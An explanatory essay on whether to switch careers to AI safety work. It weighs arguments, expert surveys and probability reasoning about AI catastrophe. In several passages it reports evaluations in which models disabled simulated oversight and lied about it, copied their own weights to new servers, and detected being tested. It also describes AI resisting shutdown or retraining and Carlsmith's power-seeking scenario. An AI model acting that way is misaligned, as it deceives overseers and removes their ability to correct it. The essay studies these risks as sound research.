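# Deciding whether to change careers over AI risk when the arguments cannot be settled

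## The decision and the claims it rests on

Some people who conclude that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe consider leaving their jobs for AI safety work, meaning research, policy, communication or support work intended to lower that risk. The choice is harder than most career changes because the danger is in the future, specialists disagree about how large it is, and almost nobody can check the whole argument before having to decide.

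A hypothetical 32-year-old woman writes software for a company that supplies hospitals with patient records systems. Her job is secure and does some good, because a doctor who sees an allergy on the screen knows not to prescribe the drug. She has read the case for AI risk and finds it plausible. She has looked for a flaw in the argument and found none, but she cannot confirm the argument either, since several of its steps concern machines that do not exist yet.

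Her choice rests on five claims:

1. Transformative AI arrives while her work can still matter. (Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress, or by being able to take over if its goals conflicted with people's.)
2. It carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
3. More people working on the problem would lower that risk.
4. She could be one of the people who help.
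5. Helping in this way would do more good than her present work.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. She might expect a catastrophe but think nothing can prevent it, or admire the people trying to prevent it but know she would be bad at their jobs.

Two of the claims are about the world rather than the engineer: that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, and that more people working on it would lower that risk. She has no reason to change jobs if the risk is negligible, or if it is huge but nobody can reduce it. The combined claim is that both are true, and p is its probability.

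### The threat

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists yet. The fear of losing control of one goes back to founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, and much of it now comes from how developers build AI. They train a system on examples and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully predict what it will learn to pursue. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, gives an example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game, but the system might instead plan better than its owners and have access to money, computers and other people's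 networks. If it pursued the wrong goal competently, it might hide the mismatch and resist correction, because shutdown or retraining would stop it from reaching that goal. The report uses "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result.

Others think such an outcome implausible. For it to happen, an AI system must be capable of defeating human control and tend to use its capabilities that way, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Some sceptics doubt that AI will ever become that capable, and some expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, regards AI as a "normal technology"; in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment he rejected the claims that superintelligence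 is imminent and that AI is a passing fad. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's reply to an essay by Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the two find the usual notion of superintelligence incoherent and expect people and organisations to stay in control, with controlling AI becoming a growing share of human work. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025), a scientist at the Astera Institute, considers the objection that people could just switch the machines off. He answers that Facebook would be hard to switch off too, because powerful interests come to depend on such systems. He finds more merit in the argument that laws, norms and institutions will restrain AI as they restrain other powerful actors, provided that they can keep pace with it.

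He also thinks the debate over losing control of AI obscures a simpler danger. AI that speeds up science would speed up the discovery of cheap ways to kill people in large numbers, whoever controls it. So the engineer could find loss of control far-fetched and still accept that transformative AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe.

### Why nobody can prove or refute the risk

The event has no precedent, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a rate, and nobody can test it by experiment. Theory does not yet make up for this lack of evidence. Nielsen compares the subject with climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about warming because they believed different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and consensus followed in the 1980s and 1990s. The climate was also easier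 to study because it follows physical laws that modellers can write down, whereas a superintelligence might act in some decisive way that people could not work out beforehand.

Nielsen's earlier essay, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), gives deeper reasons for the stalemate. It describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to construct a strong argument, no matter how able the people making it are.

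The most direct way to argue for the danger is to describe a concrete path to extinction. A more complete description makes a better argument, but it is also more useful to anyone who wants to follow the path. Nielsen's example is an antimatter bomb. Convincing instructions that let almost anyone build one cheaply would win the argument but also create the risk. Careful writers therefore leave the steps out, and critics then complain that the case is vague. Nielsen (2026) later did the same in *Which Future?*, printing a talk without its section on specific viruses that could cause pandemics, although all of that material was already public.

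The missing detail weakens the sceptic's position too. It is fair to object that someone has no concrete scenario when they fear a meteor strike or natural pandemic. The objection has less force against AI risk, because people who did have such a scenario would have good reason to keep quiet. But a groundless fear would also lack details, so the engineer can infer little from the vagueness in either direction.

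A strong enough argument also changes what people do, and so may prevent what it predicts. Nielsen points out that if someone had shown convincingly around 1940 that a nuclear weapon would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build one. He sees climate change as a partial example, because fear of warming helped to drive investment in renewable energy. When he wrote, the use of renewables had been growing by about 15 per cent a year, compared with a few per cent at most for fossil fuels.

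This makes it hard to judge afterwards whether a warning was right. People who dismiss AI risk often recall the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Programmers had spent years repairing code before the date, so the uneventful New Year is weak evidence on whether the fear was a false alarm or the repairs prevented a disaster.

The remaining paradox is that if a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, the route does not need a superhuman mind, because a human has already found it. Whatever is special to superintelligence is beyond what anyone can describe. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called this barrier "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen does not think it wholly opaque, since a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics and could not prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The barrier is a problem for the sceptic because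 a defence against every attack people can think of may not cover the ones they can't. A believer might answer that the details are unnecessary, since someone playing Go against a far stronger program can expect to lose without knowing which move will beat them. But the comparison holds only if people and machines end up as opponents, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

Nielsen argues that all three obstacles would exist whether the fear were well founded or nonsense. They obstruct good arguments against the risk as much as good arguments for it, and he thinks this is partly why people fall back on "vibe and tribe". The engineer can neither fault the case nor confirm it, but this does not show that she has read too little, and she would run into the same obstacles in another year of reading.

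### What she can check now

Her five claims are not equally out of reach, though, and parts of each are open to inspection.

To assess the danger itself, the engineer can follow what researchers call precursor capabilities, the lesser abilities an AI system would need before it could escape control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several that evaluators can already track, including autonomous replication (a system copying itself to new machines), resistance to shutdown, and the ability to improve the software scaffolding that lets the system act. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. In another test, a model copied what the researchers presented as its own code and weights (the numbers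 that make up a trained model) to new servers. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged these abilities rudimentary and well short of what loss of control would require, but improving. Such a judgement dates quickly, so the engineer should look for the newest measurements before relying on it.

This kind of evidence is limited in two ways. First, models now regularly detect that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour hard to interpret. Similarly, a car whose software can detect an emissions test may pass it and still pollute on the road. Second, a precursor is a long way from a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to determine reliably whether, or how, today's capabilities and tendencies would scale up to loss of control. A run of reassuring or alarming results from precursor tests should still change her estimate of the risk,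 but it cannot settle how large the risk is.

Whether more people would lower the risk depends partly on whether the field is short of people, which is the easier part for her to check. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, told its interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, had about 30 potentially valuable projects and the staff for one or two a quarter. At that pace the list would take about four to seven and a half years. Todd is an advocate with a new book urging such career moves, but METR could confirm or correct his figure by email. It is harder to find out whether finishing the projects would make a catastrophe less likely, and the backlog is not evidence that it would.

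Some of the work might make things worse. Nielsen's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers worried about safety helped develop it. It made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start a heavily funded race towards superintelligence. Nielsen accepts that alignment work, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, reduces certain kinds of risk. But he believes that many of the people doing it at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. He would prefer people to build up governance and defences outside the AI companies.

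This argument depends on whether faster progress would do more harm than powerful systems that developers understand and control less well, which nobody has measured. Two years earlier, Nielsen had called the choice a dilemma and said he was torn. But the engineer can ask the question about a particular job without resolving it for the whole field. Nielsen's objection can be raised against a job making an AI company's product better behaved, but mostly not against one helping hospitals detect an engineered epidemic. "More people would lower the risk" may be true of one job and false of the other, so her p may differ from job to job.

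She can learn most, and soonest, about whether she herself could help, by writing to organisations, applying for posts and attempting a small piece of the work. Todd says the field needs more than researchers. In surveys, organisations that 80,000 Hours considers effective often named operations staff, who manage, hire and keep accounts, as their greatest shortage. He adds that communications and policy are short of people too, and he thinks newcomers can move into such roles within a couple of months. Employers' replies to her applications would be better evidence of whether she could do so than his optimistic estimate.

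The claim that changing careers would do more good than her present work depends on all the other claims and on her values. She is well placed to judge what her records software does for patients. But to compare that with a small change in the chance of a catastrophe, she must decide how much people alive now count against people who might live later, and she can't settle that by measurement. Trends in what AI systems do give her some evidence about whether transformative AI will arrive in time for her work to matter, but Todd's own scenarios range from 2029 to a plateau lasting decades.

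### Uncertainty without agreed odds

Nobody knows how an ordinary die will land, but everybody agrees that its six faces are equally likely, so the chance of a six is one in six. If somebody suspects that the die is loaded, 600 throws will come close to settling the question, because a fair die should give about 100 sixes. Since Frank Knight in 1921, economists have used the word "risk" for situations like this, where people can calculate the odds.

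A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe this century has none of these features. There is no agreed mechanism and no series of throws, and informed people give answers that range from negligible to very likely. This is called deep uncertainty, which means that informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that should produce them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds disagreement over how to value the possible outcomes. The engineer faces all three disagreements. People who picture AI as a successor species and people who picture it as something like electricity are using different models, so they would read the same test results differently and still disagree about the probability of disaster. Two people who agreed on the model and the probability could still differ over how much more weight to give a distant catastrophe than a patient's allergy today.

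She can still put a number on what she believes. A credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose her credence that transformative AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe is 0.5, and her credence that more people working on the risk would lower it, if there is such a risk, is 0.6. Her credence that both claims are true is then p = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Probabilities for dice are multiplied in the same way, but anyone can test whether a die lands on six about one time in six. The 0.3 summarises her own judgement, and a colleague who had read the same books could arrive at 0.03 without making any mistake she could point to.

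The number p is also different from the "probability of doom" that people in the field ask each other about. Nielsen objects to that phrase because it implies the outcome is fixed, when it depends on what people choose to do. The combined claim avoids this problem because half of it is about what people's work can change.

To get from credences to a choice she needs one more idea. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a game pays one pound for each spot on the face of a die, the expected value of a throw is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) ÷ 6, or £3.50. No single throw pays that amount, but over many throws the average comes close to it. For the engineer's options, with p as her credence in the combined claim, the formula is:

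expected value = p × (good done if the combined claim is true) + (1 − p) × (good done if it is false)

She would work this out for changing career and for staying, then compare the results. Everyone who does this calculation for a die gets the same answer, but here the answer depends on p. At p = 0.3, the good she would do if the combined claim is true counts ten times as much as at p = 0.03, and that difference alone may reverse the decision.

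The engineer may prefer to put off the decision until the evidence improves. Bengio and colleagues describe the same temptation among governments, which may commit to useless measures if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Waiting is a choice for the engineer too, since she would stay at the records company in the meantime.

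## How much weight a persuasive argument deserves

The engineer finds the case for AI risk plausible. How much this should raise her confidence in it depends on how often she would find a wrong argument just as plausible.

Scott Alexander recalls in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, how easily arguments convinced him when he was young. He read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it so obviously correct that he hardly bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed devastating, but the replies to them made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He went back and forth like this for several more rounds, until he read other cranks. Each had seemingly unanswerable evidence, but their theories contradicted one another, since Noah's Flood cannot be a folk memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change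 in the Earth's orbit. Some of the arguments that had convinced him therefore had to be wrong. He did not want to spend thirty years studying the ancient Near East, so he decided to believe the archaeology professors. If someone now offers him a clever new theory of the Bronze Age, he agrees that it makes sense but does not change his mind.

Alexander calls this epistemic learned helplessness. He limits it mostly to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere.

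The policy follows from a rule of probability. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is. Here the evidence is that the engineer finds an argument convincing. If false arguments in a field convince her as often as true ones, the ratio is 1, and she should not change her belief.

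Suppose that before reading anything she thought the danger was 5 per cent likely to be real, and that an argument of this kind convinces her 80 per cent of the time if its conclusion is true and 60 per cent of the time if it is false. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 50 would be true and 950 false. She would find 40 of the true ones convincing (80 per cent of 50) and 570 of the false ones (60 per cent of 950). Of the 610 claims that convinced her, 40 would be true, or about 6.6 per cent, so being convinced should raise her estimate of the danger only from 5 per cent to about 6.6 per cent.

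If she were a better judge and fell for only 10 per cent of false arguments, 95 false claims would convince her instead of 570. Her credence should then rise to 40 out of 135, or about 30 per cent.

| Convinces her if true | Convinces her if false | Likelihood ratio | Credence if it convinces her | Credence if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 6.6% | 2.6% |
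| 80% | 10% | 8 | 30% | 1.2% |

The last column applies to sceptics. A poor judge of these arguments learns little from finding them weak, too.

Earlier the engineer put the probability of the danger at 0.5 and that of the combined claim, p, at 0.3. If she started at 5 per cent and judges arguments as poorly as the middle row assumes, the probability of the danger should be 0.066 and p should be 0.066 × 0.6, or about 0.04. If she is the better judge in the bottom row, p should be about 0.18. To defend 0.5, she would have to have started at about 43 per cent if she is the poor judge, or 11 per cent if she is the good one.

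Reading more versions of the same argument does not help much. Ten independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise a probability of 5 per cent to about 48 per cent. But she should count ten essays that restate one case as closer to a single argument.

The rule does not supply the starting figure. Noah Wilson writes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the people he tried to persuade often replied that people always fear new technology will cause a catastrophe, and each time it doesn't happen. This record is a reason to start with a low figure, but it is a biased sample, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

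She can investigate the other input, how often false arguments convince her, as Alexander did. She could read the best case that superintelligence will arrive within a few years, the best case that it is decades away, and the best case that it will never come. At most one of these can be right, so if all three convince her, at least two false arguments have done so.

### What the arguments do to readers

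Alexander also ran an experiment in 2016, which he reports in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. He asked about 3,000 of his blog's readers to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of each reader's birth date. Four essays argued that AI poses a risk. The fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. Readers then rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10, and about half had also rated it beforehand.

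Average concern rose by 0.5 points. The real essays did significantly better than the placebo, but the differences among the four were too small to distinguish from chance. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

Several things could have distorted the result. One commenter counted 3,627 people in the first survey and 2,347 in the follow-up, a dropout rate of 35 per cent. Those who stayed may have been the ones who liked the subject. Another commenter pointed out that participants could tell a real essay from the placebo and might have raised their ratings out of politeness. Alexander had skipped the first rating for half the sample partly to guard against this, and the two halves gave similar results. But all the participants were readers of his blog, and he had written one of the essays.

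He also asked about separate steps in the argument, such as whether a superintelligent AI would turn hostile, where the average rating rose from 6.4 to 6.8. Some essays focused on particular steps, but he found little sign that their readers' ratings changed more on those steps. He suggests that people who became more worried in general may have raised their ratings for every step, though the data were too noisy to confirm this. If he is right, a reader who thinks she has assessed each step may only have applied the same overall impression to all of them.

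Alexander's design could not show whether readers tell good arguments from bad, because the placebo did not claim to be an argument for AI risk. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (Katja Grace and Nathan Young, 2024) came closer to testing that. They polled about 570 Americans, recruited through the online service Positly, in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the likelihood again.

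In the main round, 65 per cent of estimates did not change, 20 per cent rose and 15 per cent fell. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 per cent. Grace and Young included a decoy among the eleven arguments. They introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It ranked third from the top for being compelling, but third from the bottom for raising people's estimates.

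In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them, and 12 left them unchanged. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 times. Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments, and in later rounds estimates rose overall. They think the counterarguments caused the earlier fall, but they did not randomly assign who saw them, and they describe the exercise as a small and scrappy poll. People also gave substantially lower estimates when they answered by choosing from buttons showing ranges.

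A reader of the post suggested answering each counterargument, which might reverse the effect again or cancel it. That would repeat Alexander's experience with Velikovsky, when his opinion depended on whose reply he had read last. The engineer can check whether this happens to her by writing down her credence after reading the case for AI risk, after the best reply, and after the answer to that reply. If it swings from 0.5 to 0.1 and back, her final 0.5 depends mostly on where she stopped reading.

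These effects may be larger or smaller for her. Alexander's volunteers read their essays six years before ChatGPT existed, and the people Grace and Young polled did not have careers that depended on the answer.

### Whether to judge the arguments at all

If people judge these arguments so badly, perhaps they shouldn't rely on their own judgement. Michael Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, defends that conclusion for public controversies in general. He compares three strategies for an ordinary person who wants true beliefs. She can adopt the view of most experts (which he calls credulity), suspend judgement, or weigh the evidence and arguments herself (critical thinking).

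Huemer argues that when experts agree, a non-expert gains nothing by thinking the question through if she ends up agreeing with them, and if she ends up disagreeing, she is more likely to be wrong than they are. If the experts disagree, then people who know more than she does have failed to settle the question, so she has little reason to trust any answer she reaches. Someone whose own eyes were right 60 per cent of the time would instead use an instrument that was right 80 per cent of the time.

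She might try counting her own opinion alongside those of the experts. Huemer answers that her opinion should then weigh less than a typical expert's, so it would hardly change the total, and that people tend to give their own impressions too much weight. He adds that a professor will not adopt a student's answer to a hard question in ethics just because the student says he studied it carefully. Huemer finds it odd, then, to tell the student to rely on a method that isn't good enough to convince the professor.

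Experts disagree about AI catastrophe, so Huemer would advise the engineer to suspend judgement. That advice is less useful to her than to someone who only wants to avoid a false belief. Even if she takes no position on whether the danger is real, she still has to decide whether to leave her job, and that decision depends partly on whether she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

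Huemer also makes an exception for decisions a person faces in her own life. Experts have not published on these, so she may have to think for herself. The engineer's choice is partly of that kind. No expert has a view on whether she would be good at running a safety organisation's accounts, or on what her records software does for patients. Even if Huemer is right about the danger, she has to work out those parts on her own. His other exception is for questions that are not hard to resolve but where many experts, perhaps through bias, have not seriously weighed the evidence.

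Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that nobody can follow the experts without some critical thinking. A person must work out who the relevant experts are and, unless someone has polled them, what most of them believe. This is a serious difficulty for AI risk, since machine-learning researchers, forecasters and philosophers all have some claim to be the experts. The conference paper *Critical thinking and epistemic responsibility* (2013) also objects that Huemer wrongly describes critical thinkers as people who reject all reliance on authority.

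Vaidya's other main reply is that critical thinking has value beyond reliability, because it shapes how a person evaluates information and lets her give rational assent to what she believes. He also notes that a beginner sometimes finds a counterexample that a specialist has missed. The first point gives the engineer a reason to understand the case before she gives up a career for it, but not to think that her estimate is more accurate than anyone else's.

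Alexander does not want everyone to adopt his defence. He thinks people without it are more likely to become terrorists, homeopaths or followers of Velikovsky, but he concedes that they are also the only people who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong and publicise the possibility enough for others to consider it. If AI is going to cause a catastrophe, the first people to say so must have taken a strange argument seriously.

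His solution is also harder to apply here. Velikovsky's readers could defer to a profession that agreed he was wrong, but there is no such agreement about AI. If the engineer refused to let arguments change her mind, she would keep whatever opinion she had before she started reading, which may have come from films.

### More effort on one side

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, has objected that people have put more effort into finding arguments for AI risk than against it. If so, the engineer would meet more and better arguments for the danger even if the truth favoured neither side. According to the economist Philip Trammell, sceptics also tend to leave the field. A one-sided search makes her more likely to meet a convincing case if the danger is not real, which brings the likelihood ratio in the earlier calculation closer to 1.

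*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that the media and opinion pieces sometimes cover criticism of fears about AI existential risk extensively, but that academics have paid it much less attention. It aims to set out and evaluate three arguments common in the popular press.

A commenter on Sempere's post replied that the imbalance matters less in an old debate. The number of good objections is limited, and even a few critics will find most of them in time. Suppose a decisive objection exists and each year of one critic's work has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Five years of work would have a 41 per cent chance of finding it, and fifty years would have a more than 99 per cent chance. After those fifty years, it would matter little if believers had done ten times as much work on their side. So the engineer should care more about how much work critics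 have done in total than about how it compares with the work of believers.

How much this reply helps depends on which arguments are being debated. The general worry about machines that escape control goes back to Turing and Wiener. Arguments about the systems companies build now are only a few years old, and critics have had much less time to examine them. She can give Sempere's objection more weight when an argument depends on how current systems behave.

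### Arguments with many steps

The case for AI risk also has many steps, and an argument with many steps can be weak even if each one looks likely. If six premises must all be true and each has an 80 per cent chance, the conclusion has about a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶). If each has a 60 per cent chance, that falls to about 5 per cent.

Joseph Carlsmith wrote the case out in this form while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The argument in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, has six premises about the period up to 2070:

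1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and have an accurate model of what gaining power over people would achieve.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build versions that would never seek power in unintended ways than versions that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
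4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and arrived at about 5 per cent. In May 2022, thirteen months after publishing, he added that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. He had called the first figure highly unstable. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, small changes to each can change the result a lot. Raising every premise from 60 to 68 per cent moves the total from about 5 per cent to about 10. Few people could say with confidence whether 60 or 68 per cent better describes their view of a single premise.

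One objection to multiplying the probabilities is that the premises are not independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of rain on Saturday and a 50 per cent chance that a club cancels its Saturday match. Multiplying gives a 25 per cent chance of both, but if the club cancels only when it rains, the chance is 50 per cent. Carlsmith allows for this by asking how likely each premise is if all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying is then correct, provided the person estimating imagines that the earlier premises are true. By the fourth premise, she has to picture a world in which companies badly want to deploy such systems and safe versions are much harder to build. If she bases her estimate on the present world instead, it may well be too low.

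Splitting an argument into steps can also make its estimated probability too low. A cautious reader who never gives a step more than 80 per cent will get at most 26 per cent after multiplying six of them, even if most are close to certain. At 99 per cent each, the result would be 94 per cent.

Another objection is that more than one argument may lead to the same conclusion. Carlsmith says his is not the only version of the worry, and Nielsen's fear of cheap weapons, for instance, does not depend on the third premise. If two independent arguments each had a 5 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 9.75 per cent.

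In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reverse the method by asking how humanity might survive, and they name four ways. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying people, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that aims to. Destruction requires all four to fail, so they multiply together the chance that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

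If each of the four ways of surviving has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. A pessimist who gives each a 10 per cent chance gets about 66 per cent, and an optimist who gives each a 90 per cent chance gets one in ten thousand. The pessimist's result is 6,561 times the optimist's, although their estimates of the chance that any one way fails differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist's numbers are too confident given the difficulties each way of surviving faces, and that the chance of destruction is at least 5 per cent.

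Cappelen and colleagues say that asking how humanity might survive puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain survival instead of only criticising stories of disaster. This change of framing can also change the answer. A reader who finds each of Carlsmith's premises 60 per cent likely gets a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If she also finds each way of surviving only 20 per cent likely, she gets 41 per cent. But Carlsmith asks about one kind of catastrophe by 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and include near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy. A gap between her two answers would show a mistake only if both covered the same period and outcome.

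In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that each method errs in a predictable direction. People who list routes to disaster will miss some and underestimate the risk, while people who list routes to survival will overestimate it for the same reason. His example of a missed route to survival is a world where many superhuman AI systems don't share human goals, but none can take over because the others would stop it. He proposes using the first method for a lower bound and the second for an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

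Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their estimate is an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare their method to working out whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness or a better party. Something off the list could keep him away, but that would be unusual. The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why friends miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation get through the arrival of superintelligence. Still, a missing route to survival would change the estimate much only if it were quite likely. If the engineer started from 6.25 per cent and added a fifth way of surviving with a 30 per cent chance, her figure would fall to about 4.4 per cent.

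Dung's bounds also hold only if the probabilities used to calculate them are sound. If Carlsmith overestimated the probabilities of his premises, even his original 5 per cent could be too high.

### What a layperson can check

In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) notes that most of his beliefs rest on trusting other people. For example, he brushes his teeth twice a day but has never read a study on it. In a minimal-trust investigation, a person takes one such belief, suspends that trust and follows the evidence as far as she can herself. Nobody could do this for the whole case for AI risk, but the engineer could trace one of its claims back to the data. Carlsmith's first premise suits her because part of it concerns her own field.

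METR, the testing group with the long list of unstaffed projects, measures AI systems by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. She can look up how long people took over each task, which tasks the system completed, and the curve METR fitted to those results to get the figure. She should also check how many long tasks there were, because if a system completes nearly all of them, its time horizon depends on the few it failed and on the shape of the curve, and may be little better than a guess.

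Then she can try the AI system on work she knows. Suppose her employer lets her use twelve old programming jobs that each took her about two working days. They have never been public, so the system cannot have seen her solutions in training. She gives it the same instructions she had, and its code passes the company's automated tests on nine of the twelve jobs. She then asks a colleague to review the code without telling him where it came from, and he would release only five to hospitals.

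The system completes more than half of her two-day jobs by the tests, but fewer than half by her colleague's standard. So a published time horizon might be correct for tasks marked by a computer but still overstate what the system could do in her office. Twelve jobs are also too few to settle much, since a system that passed half of such jobs in the long run would pass nine or more out of twelve about 7 per cent of the time. She could repeat the exercise with a newer system in six months and see whether the number of jobs that meet her colleague's standard has risen from five to nine.

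The result is relevant to the first premise but barely to the others. If she had given all six premises a probability of 60 per cent, and then raised the first to 80 because of the check, the conclusion's probability would rise from about 4.7 per cent to 6.2. Even certainty about the first premise would raise it only to 7.8 per cent.

To find the premise that matters most, she should read the strongest critic she can find and see which one they reject. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect people to stay in control, would presumably give the fifth premise a low probability. If she put it at 10 per cent and the other five at 80, the probability of the conclusion would fall from 26 per cent to about 3.3. She should also read a reply to the critic. For instance, Kapoor and Narayanan find the usual notion of superintelligence incoherent, and Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI of roughly human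 intelligence could be dangerous enough. If she still can't decide between 10 and 80 per cent for the fifth premise after reading both sides, a week studying the evidence on whether people could contain a misbehaving system would improve her estimate more than another test of how well AI writes code.

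## Whom to believe when experts disagree

When the engineer judged the arguments for herself, she got values of p from 0.04 to 0.3, depending on how easily she thinks such arguments persuade her. She could also consider the views of people who know more than she does, but they disagree, so she has to decide whom to trust.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert more than a rival. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

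1. the arguments the experts give, and how they answer each other
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. how other experts rate them, including through degrees and posts
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Experts' arguments can help a listener decide whom to believe even if she can't tell whether they are sound. Goldman gives the example of a debate in which one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other rebuts none. The listener may take this as a sign, though not proof, that the first expert knows more. Goldman thinks quick, smooth answers can also be a sign of knowledge, but a much weaker one, since debaters and coached witnesses practise them.

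The engineer can avoid most of the influence of polished delivery by reading a written exchange, such as the essay by Kapoor and Narayanan and the critic's reply to it. She could list each side's main points and mark those the other side has answered. If both sides have left about the same number of points unanswered, the list won't help her choose, and she will need the other four kinds of evidence.

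### What experts estimate

AI Impacts, a research project co-founded by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers several times, including 2,778 people in 2023 who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the same median as in a 2022 survey of 738 researchers. When the question specified that people had lost control of the AI, the median was higher, at 10 per cent, even though this is only one of the ways such a catastrophe could happen. AI systems were far weaker when these researchers answered, so the engineer should check the newer survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026 before relying on these figures.

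A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of the 2023 respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Most people who receive such surveys don't reply, which could bias the results in either direction. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer, but so may people who are tired of hearing about it.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared specialists with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within months or a few years. In the Institute's first report, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI specialists. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger,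 Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

None of these figures is an estimate of p, which depends on whether the risk is serious and whether more people working on it would reduce it. Someone who puts extinction at 0.4 per cent might still call that serious, since few people would board a plane with a 1 in 250 chance of crashing. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent might think nobody can reduce the risk, so their p would be close to zero.

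### Experts who share a source

Goldman shows that the agreement of many experts may add little to the opinion of one, so siding with the majority may not be a reliable way to decide whom to believe.

Suppose the engineer starts with a credence of 5 per cent that the danger is real. An expert she knows believes it is. He would believe this 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 20 per cent of the time if it weren't, so his belief has a likelihood ratio of 3. That raises her odds from 5:95 to 15:95, a probability of about 14 per cent. A second expert who was just as reliable and reached the same view independently would raise it to about 32 per cent. But if the second expert believes whatever the first one does, he would have agreed whether or not the danger was real, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and her credence should stay at 14 per cent.

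If she met ten such followers and mistook them for ten independent experts, she would end up more than 99.9 per cent sure.

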